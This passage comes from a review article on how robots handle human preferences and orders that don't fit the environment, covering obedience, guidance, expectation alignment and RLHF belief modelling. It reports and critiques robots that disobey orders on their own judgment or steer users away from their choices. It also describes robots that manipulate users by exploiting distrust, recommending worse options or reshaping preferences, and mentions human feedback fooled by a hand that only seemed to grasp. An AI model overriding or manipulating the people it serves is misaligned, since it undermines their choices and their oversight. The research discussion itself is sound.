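They come closest to asking whether a preference fits the task in their conclusion, where they write that, for the team, "we do not know if the human's personal values are the best" for the job. The limitations sections don't follow this up. The chapter and the paper on the two experiments both mention that there were only two objectives and two possible actions, that most people lean towards health, and that the scenario is simplified. The paper on the first 12 students mentions the two objectives and the uniform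 starting estimate. None of the three publications mentions, as a limitation, preferences that the environment makes impossible or self-defeating.

The University of Michigan press release *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) describes a related limitation. The method assumes that a person's preferences stay the same throughout the mission, although someone who is running out of time may reasonably take more risks. Bhat says the next step is to remove this assumption. To anticipate such a change, the adviser would also need to track how much time was left.

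### Guiding a person to a better plan

In the town search, the adviser has no better goal to persuade the participant to accept. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues studied the opposite situation in their 2017 work on shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with help from software. The arm can reach either bottle in the earlier example, so the user's preference for the left one is compatible with the task but has a drawback.

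To predict how the user will respond, the robot uses a bounded-memory model, in which people react only to the last few steps. If the robot's recent movements show that its goal differs from the user's, the user switches to the robot's goal with probability $\alpha$, called the user's adaptability. The user's joystick doesn't move the arm directly, so the robot can start moving right while the user is still pushing left and then see what the user does.

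The robot can't observe $\alpha$, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and updates the probabilities after each disagreement. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The robot's initial estimate is the average, 0.5. If the user sees the arm moving right and keeps pushing left, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$, the chance of such a refusal, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The estimate falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to about 0.17 after two.

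Whether the robot should keep guiding depends on how much it could gain. Suppose the better bottle is worth 2 points more, and a failed attempt to persuade the user loses 1 point for the wasted time and reduced trust. Guiding is then worthwhile if $2\alpha > 1-\alpha$, that is, if $\alpha$ is above one third. The robot would try once, and if the user refused, it would go to the left bottle. The full method plans several steps ahead, so it can also account for what the first attempt reveals about the user.

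In a user study, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that teams performed better with this method than with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and that users still trusted the robot. The improvement depends on the robot being right about which bottle is better. If it is wrong, it will guide adaptable people away from a good choice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of value alignment research, cites the user study as one of only two in its survey in which people examined or interacted with a system to assess alignment.

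### Later ways of deciding when to yield

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes the bounded-memory model as one of the models that guide research on mutual adaptation. More recent methods still have robots lead some people and follow others, but measure resistance differently.

Mahmud and colleagues study a person and a robot who carry an object together through gaps between obstacles. The robot calculates the cost of each route from its length and its risk of collision. It assumes that people misjudge both, for example by underestimating large risks. With one setting of their model, a person perceives an 80% risk as about 62%. The robot leads at first, and the person's stubbornness $\phi$ grows as long as the team follows a route that the person probably doesn't want:

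$$\phi = \phi_0\,e^{g/\eta}$$

In this formula, $\phi_0$ is the initial stubbornness, $g$ is the discomfort that has built up and $\eta$ is the person's tolerance. The robot follows the person once $\phi$ exceeds 1. For example, if $\phi_0$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 5 and the person has a 70% chance at each step of preferring another way, the person takes over after five steps and stays in charge until the end.

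Twenty people provided feedback for the study, and the researchers then tested in simulation whether the method improved performance. They count a gap as an option only if it is wider than the robot, and they assume that both partners know the whole environment. Every route that a stubborn person might insist on is therefore passable, and the robot can safely give in. If the person could insist on a gap that was too narrow, giving in would leave the team stuck.

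*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) comes closer to checking for fit. Before starting, the robot works out which of its possible moves still allow it to complete its task, and which moves the person would have to make from time to time. In one example, the person keeps placing objects along a diagonal, and the robot can switch from the arrangement it had been working towards to one that includes the diagonal and still completes the task. The robot asks the person to do something differently only when the person departs from the necessary moves too often. Adapting by default makes sense here because the robot has already calculated what it can accommodate.

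Robots can also estimate a person's willingness from conversation. The system in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) divides the steps of a task between itself and a person according to how likely the person is to help. In a small simulated test, it initially assigned every step to the person. After one refusal, its estimate of the person's willingness dropped to 0.25, and within two time steps it had taken over all but two steps. This estimate has the same limitation as $\alpha$, because it doesn't show whether the robot can do a step instead of the person.

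### Choosing who should adapt

*Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether it or its partner should change plans. The agent plays Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. A fast program checks about seven times a second for conflicts, such as both cooks fetching the same ingredient or heading towards each other in a narrow corridor. When it finds one, it calls a slower language model, GPT-4o, to work out a solution.

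If the cooks are about to collide, the language model receives both cooks' routes and a list of possible detours with their lengths, and it chooses the shortest detour that avoids the collision. The agent moves aside if that detour is its own, and otherwise asks the other cook to move. This check uses the kitchen's actual layout, so it could show that only one cook has room to give way.

Liu and colleagues asked 32 volunteers to rate the agent's suggestions in 20 situations. The volunteers found the suggestions reasonable and consistent in nearly 75% of the situations. Ratings varied widely in some situations, and the researchers found that people disagreed about how burdensome the suggestions were and who should give way. One request for the other cook to move averaged only 0.33 for reasonableness, while the best suggestions averaged 4.00. People might also care about more than the length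 of a detour. For example, someone carrying hot soup might prefer to keep going even if stepping back would be quicker for the team.

The volunteers judged the suggestions but didn't have to follow them during a game. The researchers measured the agent's scores in games with a simple program that never adapted or communicated. In the most cramped of the three kitchens, the agent and this partner averaged 76.6 points, while two of the programs playing together scored zero. These results show that the agent is good at getting out of the way, but not whether people would move when asked or whether the team would do better if they did.

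### Whether guidance is manipulation

A robot that guides people may change what they want as well as what they do. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that people form their preferences partly from their own past behaviour. If a robot repeatedly guides a user to the right-hand bottle, the user may eventually choose it unguided, and the robot would then record this as the user's own preference. They also argue that robots influence people more than other devices do, citing studies in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet and changed their answers to match a group of robots.

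Their objection also applies to robots that only try to please. Personalised behaviour affects what a person does next, and a robot that has to predict its user could succeed by making the user more predictable. The article draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It concludes that any change in behaviour caused by a robot creates new preferences, but the evidence it cites shows only that this can happen.

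It is hard to say which kinds of influence are objectionable. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) counts a robot as influential if its new way of acting earns it more reward and leads the person to act differently. By that definition, a robot influences the owner of the eight boxes if it increases its reward by changing what the owner does, whether it tells the owner how wide the shelf is or lies. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that learn what people want by steering them into situations where their actions are more revealing.

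*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) defines manipulation more narrowly, as recommending an option that the system knows isn't the best one for the user. Guiding someone to the right-hand bottle would be acceptable if that bottle really is better for them, but manipulative if the robot knew it was better only for the team. Some of the systems in that paper can improve the group's result only by giving some users worse advice.

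Trust-aware robots have a particular incentive to manipulate people. Bhat and colleagues describe earlier simulations that used a "reverse psychology" model, in which people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot rewarded only for the result can then exploit distrust by recommending the action that would earn it less reward. The earlier researchers prevented this by also rewarding the robot for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues instead assume that distrustful people use their own judgement, which removes the problem as long as the robot and the person have the same priorities. That solution doesn't work for a robot like the one in the bottle study, which guides people because its priorities differ from theirs.

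Nikolaidis and colleagues can reply that their robot gives way to people who resist, and that this protects trust. The concern about trust is reasonable, since *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes evidence that people lose trust in an AI system that contradicts them when they feel confident, even if the system is right. The same paper warns that agreeing with people to keep their trust may reinforce their mistakes. McKinlay and colleagues also accept that overriding a badly expressed order may sometimes serve a person's underlying preference.

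But yielding only protects people who push back. The robot guides people with a high $\alpha$ the most, and $\alpha$ doesn't show why they give in. They may see that the other bottle is better, or they may be tired of arguing or assume that the robot knows best. High trust doesn't show that they have good reason to give in either, because people can trust a robot more than they should. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends aiming for enough trust to do the task and warns that too much leads people to over-rely on robots.

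A robot can also give the person a reason for its request. In one interaction in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, a person refused two requests for help, and the robot's estimate of their willingness fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. After the explanation, the person had accurate information about what the robot could do and was still free to refuse.

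## Orders and goals based on mistaken beliefs about the environment

The person who refused to help until the robot mentioned the scissors misunderstood what the robot could do. Preferences that don't fit the environment often start with a mistaken belief like this. People picture the room and the robot, ask for something that would work as they picture it, and leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Spoken instructions that refer to an object that isn't there arise in the same way. The owner who believes the 100 cm shelf is 130 cm wide expects all eight boxes to fit in a row. A robot that has measured the shelf must decide whether to follow the instruction "nothing stacked" or work out what the owner would want if they knew the shelf's real width.

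### When disobeying helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version of this decision. A person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. At every step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot uses only these orders to learn how much each feature matters.

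The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect from its own choice:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\right]$$

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Suppose a person gives the best order nine times in ten, and the tenth order is worth 5 points less than the best one. A robot that knew the person's preferences perfectly would obey 90% of orders and have an average advantage of 0.5 points per order.

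The main result is that a robot can always do at least as well as a blindly obedient one by averaging over the preferences the person might have, given the orders so far, and picking the best action for that average. It does better than the obedient robot unless the person's orders are always optimal, in which case it obeys. The proof assumes that each decision is independent of the last and that the robot has an accurate model of the person. In that model, people make random mistakes but are more likely to give better orders.

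Mistaken beliefs cause systematic errors. An owner who wrongly thinks the second shelf is too weak will never order a box onto it, and a robot that treats the owner's errors as random will become more and more confident that the owner dislikes that shelf.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots that lacked a feature the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had followed every order. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

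The box example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the robot can shelve four, six or eight boxes, and its model of the owner includes only the number shelved. Eight is best if the owner likes shelved boxes, and four is best if the owner dislikes them. Six is never the best choice under this model, so the robot will never follow an order to shelve six. If the model also includes stacking, the order makes sense, because six is the most that fit in a row without stacking.

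Milli and colleagues use such unexplained orders to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys the first $B$ orders whatever they are. For each one, it finds the preferences that would make that single order most likely, and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action:

$$\tilde{O} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{preferences fitted to order } i \text{ favour order } i\right]$$

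If the list of features is adequate, nearly every order should pass the test. If $\tilde{O}$ is well below 1, the list is probably incomplete and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test can still fail to detect a missing feature if the listed features happen to explain the orders.

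*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes a more gradual approach called situational confidence, which weights each human correction according to how well the robot's current hypothesis explains it. Both methods can show that the robot has misunderstood the person, but neither identifies what the person had in mind.

### What the user expected to happen

A robot can model the user's beliefs about the environment separately from its own. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot would use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user expected good tea, and suggests that the robot climb a ladder to fetch better leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still learn from the suggestion that the user wants better tea.

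The method uses the robot's model of the environment, the user's beliefs about the robot and the environment, the stated goal, and the user's plan. The user's full goal is unknown and includes the stated one. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot could carry out some plan $\pi$ that achieves it without achieving the full goal:

$$\text{end}_R(\pi) \supseteq G_{\text{stated}} \quad \text{but} \quad \text{end}_R(\pi) \not\supseteq G_{\text{full}}$$

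Here $\text{end}_R(\pi)$ is the set of facts that are true in the robot's model after the plan. To look for the full goal, the robot simulates the user's plan in the user's model. The resulting set of facts contains everything the user wants, including good tea, but also incidental facts, such as the ladder having been used.

Asking "are you sure that's all you want?" doesn't work, because users can't list conditions they have never imagined failing. For example, people who ask for tea don't specify that it should be made with water. But they can answer questions about a single fact, so the robot asks about one fact at a time, and only when it can't achieve the whole expected result.

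It chooses its questions partly by how well each fact explains the user's plan. The probability that the user wants fact $f$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,|C(\text{user's plan}) - C(\text{best plan that includes } f)|}$$

where $C$ counts steps and $\beta$ reflects how efficiently the user plans. Suppose the user's plan has seven steps, and the shortest way to make any tea has three. If good tea needs all seven, it gets a weight of 1. A fact that is also true of the three-step tea gets a weight of only 0.018 when $\beta = 1$. It would make little sense to fetch a ladder for leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

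The robot stops asking when it has a plan that achieves everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about. It also stops if the user confirms something it can't achieve, alone or together with the rest of the goal.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one condition from each goal and gave the simulated user an over-optimistic model, in which actions had fewer requirements and fewer side effects. The robot did not need to ask any questions in 13 problems because it could achieve everything the user expected. In the block-stacking problems, it asked 84% to 95% of the possible questions. In one problem about planetary rovers, it averaged 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, which is probably more than most people would tolerate.

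### Working backwards from a reward

Users may specify a reward function instead of a goal and a plan. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward as the user's attempt to bring about certain behaviour. Each of the user's expectations limits how often the robot visits a set of states. For example, the robot might have to visit a goal at least once and never enter a forbidden area.

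A reward is good enough for the user if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations in the environment they imagine. It is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation.

The paper illustrates this with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the user is mistaken about which is which, any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch will look wrong to the user. There may therefore be no single "true" reward that works in both the user's model of the environment and the correct one, although the expectation of ending up safe applies equally well to both.

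The robot doesn't know the expectations, so the algorithm infers them with linear programs, which find the best value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The variable $x(s,a)$ is how often the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)$$

so that the robot is only ever in a state where it started ($\delta$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere) or one it reached from another state. $T$ is the transition function and $\gamma$ is the discount on later visits. The algorithm has three steps:

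1. Using the user's version of $T$, find the highest total reward, $V^*$.
2. Test each state, considering only policies that earn $V^*$. One linear program looks for such a policy that visits the state. If none does, the user may want the robot to avoid it. Another looks for such a policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the user may want the robot to go there.
3. Using the robot's version of $T$, look for a policy that avoids every state in the first group, $\hat{F}$, and visits every state in the second, $\hat{G}$.

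The last step allows violations but keeps them as small as possible. Each state $i$ has a variable $d_i \geq 0$ for the size of its violation:

$$\min \sum_i d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s_i,a) = d_i \;\; (s_i \in \hat{F}), \qquad \sum_a x(s_j,a) + d_j \geq \eta \;\; (s_j \in \hat{G})$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. The paper prints 0 instead of $\eta$, but every policy would then satisfy the constraint, including one that never goes near the goal.

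If every $d_i$ is zero, the robot can act without asking. Otherwise it asks whether it needs to avoid or visit the states with violations. The robot turns a yes into a hard constraint, removes the state from the list after a no, and solves the program again. It stops when it finds a suitable policy, when no policy can satisfy the confirmed constraints, or when it has no more states to ask about.

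Mechergui and Sreedharan compared this with two earlier methods in five kinds of grid world. Minimax-regret querying, which also asks questions, solved nothing within the 30-minute limit. Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of a true one. They used a simplified version that rewarded the states in $\hat{G}$ and penalised those in $\hat{F}$, and it could not ask questions. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

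| Grid world | Size | Questions asked by the new method | Time taken by the new method (seconds) | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The new method never violates an expectation because it is assumed to know exactly what the user believes and to get its answers from a program with access to the true expectations. The useful result is that it asked few questions compared with the 81 to 144 squares in these grids. If users might have a slightly suboptimal policy in mind, the lists of candidate states get longer.

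### What to ask the owner of the shelf

Suppose the owner gives the robot 1 point for each box on the shelf and deducts half a point for each stacked box. On the 130 cm shelf the owner imagines, the best plan puts all eight boxes in a row and scores 8. On the real shelf, six boxes in a row score 6, while eight with two stacked score 7, so the robot stacks two. If the owner raises the deduction to 2 points, the stacked plan scores 4 and the robot leaves two boxes on the floor. Whatever the deduction, the robot can't put all eight boxes in a row as the owner expected.

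To keep the list of states short, suppose each state records only how many boxes are on the shelf, stacked or elsewhere. In the owner's model, every optimal plan ends with eight boxes in a row, so this goes on the list of states to visit. Seven in a row also goes on the list because those plans pass through it, even though the owner doesn't care about it. The robot can't reach either state on the real shelf, so it asks about both. If the owner insists on eight in a row, the program has no solution, and the robot correctly concludes that it can't do what the owner expects.

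But the owner is still picturing a 130 cm shelf when they answer. In the experiments, the answers reflected the true expectations, whereas a real owner might insist on eight in a row only because it seems easy. The robot should first explain that there are eight boxes, each 15 cm wide, and the shelf is 100 cm wide. It can then ask whether to stack two, leave two out or make two extra trips to the other shelf. It should give all three numbers because it can't tell from the request which one the owner has wrong. They may think the shelf is at least 120 cm wide, the boxes are no wider than 12.5 cm, or there are only six of them.

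The robot could also ask what purpose the preference serves. *Distill* (2026) describes a system that asks users whether they care about a particular action or only about its result. An owner who only wants to protect glassware might let the robot stack the two boxes that contain towels.

The robot doesn't always need to mention the mistake. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches for false beliefs but steps in only when one prevents a person from finishing a task. If there were six boxes, the owner would still be wrong about the shelf, but the robot could do what they asked.

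Another option is to change the environment. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a greenhouse robot whose user doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot waters the plants with one, shatters the hot lamps and starts a fire. The paper's method looks for the easiest changes to the environment, such as removing the hose, that bring the robot's possible results close enough to what the user expects. For the boxes, someone could move the second shelf next to the first.

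These methods assume that the robot knows what the user believes. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by giving the robot a set of possible user models. In one example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to a museum and assumes that any route will pass certain landmarks. The robot lists the places that a user with any of these models would consider unavoidable, and asks first about those it can't reach. On most 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about everything. The researchers haven't yet tested it with people.

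Language models could in principle ask such questions in ordinary conversation. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four open-weight language models the user's plan and both the robot's and the user's models of a planning problem, then told them to identify the user's full goal. None asked a question first, but the prompt requested an answer and didn't invite questions. Telling them to ask questions had mixed results. Gemma-4-26B identified the exact goal in 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rate in rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, models more often added goals the user didn't have. Another language model played the user and sometimes gave wrong answers, which may have caused some of these errors. The tested models were also fairly small, so the strongest current ones might do better.

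### Beliefs about what a robot can do

Mistaken beliefs also affect the data researchers use to train robots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that these comparisons depend on how capable people think the agent is. For example, suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for an excellent driver, but someone who wrongly assumes the car will drive perfectly may teach it to take a road it can't handle.

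In their model, people judge each action by how well they expect the agent to behave afterwards. If a person's estimate of one action's value differs by $\delta$ from the estimate that would produce the best training result, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point lowers the expected return by at most 10 points. The proof assumes noise-free comparisons of single steps and an agent that learns exactly what those comparisons imply.

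In a simulated grid with a cliff, the researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the person giving feedback thought it did. When the agent acted at random half the time, it scored −7.36 after training by someone who knew this, and −8.45 after training by someone who thought it never did. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it did better after training by someone who thought it never did than by someone who knew the true rate.

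To test whether real people's beliefs have this effect, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare 15 pairs of driving videos, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

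Participants who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds.

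A robot can also try to separate people's goals from their beliefs after collecting their choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, and so prefers that it go left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid will conclude that they value the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch of behaviour as

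$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward so far and $V$ is what the person expects to follow. The mistake about the grid ends up in $V$, which leaves $r$ as an accurate record of what they want.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to feedback. In an earlier experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. With an accurate model of what they believed, the system can credit the approval to grasping. The paper also shows that some ambiguity can remain even when the model of a person's beliefs is exact. On the shelf the owner imagines, "all eight shelved" and "nothing stacked" occur together. Approval of that picture doesn't show which matters more to the owner, so the robot has to ask.

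### When the robot is the one that is wrong

A failed check for fit is evidence that the owner is mistaken, but the robot may have measured the shelf wrongly. With the same symbols as for the household tests ($r$ for the share of requests that are impossible, $d$ and $f$ for the shares of impossible and possible requests that the check rejects), the probability that a rejected request really doesn't fit is

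$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ as before, this is 67% if one request in ten doesn't fit, but only 27% if one in fifty doesn't. The better people know their own homes, the more likely a failed check is the robot's mistake. Even when the robot is right that eight boxes won't fit, the owner may already know this and want as few stacked as possible.

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct. If the shelf were 130 cm wide but a faulty sensor measured it at 100 cm, their algorithm would wrongly classify the owner's request as misspecified. Its questions wouldn't expose the error, because they are about what the owner wants, not the shelf. If the robot mentions its measurement, the owner can tell it to measure again.

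The robot could estimate its own error rate with a test like Milli and colleagues' trial period, by running the check on arrangements the owner has already made by hand. These were clearly possible in that room, so any arrangement the check rejects is a false alarm. This would reveal errors about shelves and boxes but not about the robot's own abilities, since the owner may be able to reach places the robot can't.

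The robot can also start placing the boxes before anyone settles who is right about the shelf's width. The first six go in a row either way, and the space left over will show whether a seventh fits.

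## A cooking robot that plans with the preference, then without it

A robot can test whether a preference fits by planning twice, once with the preference and once without it. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) use this test in a system for robots that serve the same person over a long period, for example by cooking or helping them eat. The robot learns what the person likes from their reactions, so it often has to apply a preference in a situation where nobody has tried it, such as at a smaller table or in a kitchen short of ingredients.

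### Planning as a set of constraints

To make each decision, the robot builds and solves a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP). A CSP consists of variables and constraints. Each variable has a domain, which is the set of values it can take, and each constraint is either true or false for given values of one or more variables. A solution assigns each variable a value from its domain so that all the constraints are true.

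For a feeding robot, the variables include the positions of the plate and the drink, the joint angles of the arm, and the choice of ketchup, barbecue sauce or no dip. One constraint is that the plate and the drink don't collide, and another is that the arm can reach the position above the plate.

The eight-box problem is also a small CSP, with one variable for each box's position. The task constraints require every box to stay within the 100 cm shelf and no two boxes to overlap. The owner's preference adds the constraint that every box must rest directly on the shelf. Six boxes can be placed with or without this added constraint, but eight can be placed only without it.

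For each setting, engineers write a program that generates the task and safety constraints. These constraints usually leave many solutions. For example, a plate can go in many places without hitting anything. Silver and colleagues call the set of solutions a "null space", by analogy with a robot arm that can move its elbow while its hand stays still. The robot personalises its behaviour by adding learned constraints that narrow this set.

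Many of the learned constraints are ranges. If $f(v)$ is a quantity that depends on the plan, such as the amount of rice in a meal, the constraint is

$$\theta_0 \leq f(v) \leq \theta_1$$

and the robot has to learn the limits $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. Suppose a user found 100 g of rice too little but was happy with 250 g. The lower limit is somewhere between the two. If every value in between is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that 220 g is enough.

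When the robot has permission to explore, it picks the plan whose result it is least sure about. It does this by maximising the average entropy of the learned constraints, $C_p$, while still satisfying all the task and safety constraints, $C$:

$$\max_v \; \frac{1}{|C_p|}\sum_{c \in C_p} H\big(P(c(v)=\text{true})\big) \quad \text{subject to every constraint in } C$$

Entropy, $H$, is highest when the probability is 50%, so this robot would serve 175 g of rice and see whether the user complained.

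A language model handles preferences that don't reduce to a number, such as taste in books. It summarizes the user's feedback and then judges new options against the summary. When Silver and colleagues asked the model, GPT-4o-mini, for true or false, it was extremely confident even in its wrong answers. They asked it for a rating from 0 to 10 instead, and treated a rating of 8 as an 80% chance that the user would say yes.

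In three simulated settings, the system learned preferences faster and satisfied them better than four simpler methods. Participants in an online study of 60 people preferred its choices to those of a version that didn't learn, for every meal after the first. These results mostly concern preferences that the robot could satisfy. In the cleaning simulation, for example, the user was happy for the robot to clean two of the seven surfaces, and each test blocked only one surface, so at least one acceptable surface was always available.

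### Solving the problem twice

Silver and colleagues describe what the robot can do when no such option is left:

1. Generate the task and safety constraints.
2. Add the learned preference constraints.
3. Solve the whole problem, and carry out the solution if there is one.
4. If there is none, tell the user that it can't satisfy their preferences, solve the problem again without the preference constraints, and offer the user the result.

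The first attempt looks for a plan in $T \cap S$ and the second for a plan in $T$. If the solver is reliable, success on only the second attempt means the preference is incompatible with the environment, and failure on both means the robot can't do the task at all, so giving up the preference wouldn't help the user.

The robot can't distinguish the missing red box from the short shelf using these two attempts. With the short shelf, it could still satisfy the owner by shelving fewer boxes. A third attempt, with the safety and preference constraints but not the task constraints, would distinguish the two cases.

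### Cooking with too few ingredients

Silver and colleagues tested the fallback in a simulated kitchen, where a robot puts ingredients into pots, heats them on a stove and serves a meal. The robot can't overlap the pots on the stove or use more of an ingredient than is available, and the ingredients must make up a known meal. The user has a hidden preferred range for the quantity and temperature of each ingredient.

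For this experiment, the researchers limited the supplies. The robot could always make some meal, but each time an ingredient was restocked, it had only a 50% chance of having enough to satisfy the user. The researchers trained the robot for 2,500 steps, tested it on ten meals, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Robot | Meals served | Preferences met |
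|---|---|---|
| Plans again without the preferences | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Refuses to plan again | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.95 ± 0.09 |
| Ignores preferences from the start | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The score of 0.21 is probably close to the best possible. The main cooking experiments used two ingredients. If this one did too, and their supplies were independent, both would be plentiful only 25% of the time. With 100 test meals, a robot that satisfied the user at every opportunity could easily score 0.21 rather than 0.25 by chance.

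The figure of 0.95 must have a different denominator, because a robot that served a meal in 31% of tests can't have satisfied the user in 95% of them. It is presumably the share of served meals that the user liked. The user would then have been satisfied in about 29% of all tests, which is also consistent with a ceiling of 25%. On this reading, the two robots satisfied the user about equally often, and the large gap in the last column comes from how the researchers counted. Both conclusions are inferences from the set-up, since the paper doesn't give either calculation.

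The robots therefore differ mainly during a shortage, when the robot that plans again serves a meal the user dislikes and the robot that refuses serves nothing. The simulated user scores a meal 1 if it meets every preference and −1 otherwise. If a missed meal counted as 0, the robot that refuses would average about 0.28 per test and the robot that plans again would average −0.58, though a hungry person might well prefer the robot that plans again.

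Telling the user about the shortage would let them choose, but the experiment doesn't test this step. The robot with the fallback served a meal every time, and no real person received an explanation or turned down the offer. Silver and colleagues leave it to future work to address how people and robots should deal with preferences that can't be satisfied.

### What the fallback gives up

The second attempt drops every learned preference, including those that the robot could still satisfy. If the kitchen is short of rice, the robot can still serve the right amount of beans and everything at the right temperature, but it has no reason to when it plans without the preferences. The simulated user's score doesn't reflect this loss, because a meal that misses one preference scores the same as a meal that misses all four. Silver and colleagues mention, as a future improvement, dropping as few constraints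 as possible. In the cooking simulation, this would first require splitting the preferences into separate constraints, because a single constraint, that the user enjoys the meal, covers them all.

The loss could be more serious in the book-delivery simulation, where a robot hands books to someone in bed. The learned constraints include how far the person can reach as well as what they like to read. If none of the available books suited the person and the robot dropped everything it had learned, it might hold out another book beyond their reach, and the second plan would fail too. Facts about a person's body should be treated as task constraints, even if the robot has to learn them the same way it learns tastes.

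The test also depends on the robot having learned the preference correctly. The robot plans with its single best estimate of each limit. If it puts the lower limit for rice at 240 g when the user would accept 200 g, it will report a shortage when the cupboard holds 220 g. An estimate can also go out of date. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues shifted the user's preferred ranges by up to 10% every 3,000 steps. A robot that assumed stable preferences got worse after each shift, while one that cleared its memory at each shift recovered quickly.

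*Dancing Between The Lines* (Raval, 2026) extends the system with a statistical model that separates lasting preferences from effects limited to one session. The model also applies what it learns from one person or recipe to others. Such a model could help a robot avoid treating one day's poor appetite as a permanent limit, although the thesis evaluates how well the robot learns preferences and cooperates, in two simulations and a case study with 16 people.

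Silver and colleagues acknowledge that safety and competence depend on how well engineers write the programs that generate the task constraints. The test for fit depends on this too. An error in the constraints can make the robot reject a preference by mistake, as with the mismeasured shelf. It can also have the opposite effect. If the robot doesn't know that the largest pot leaks, it may approve a meal that it can't cook.

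### When the solver finds nothing

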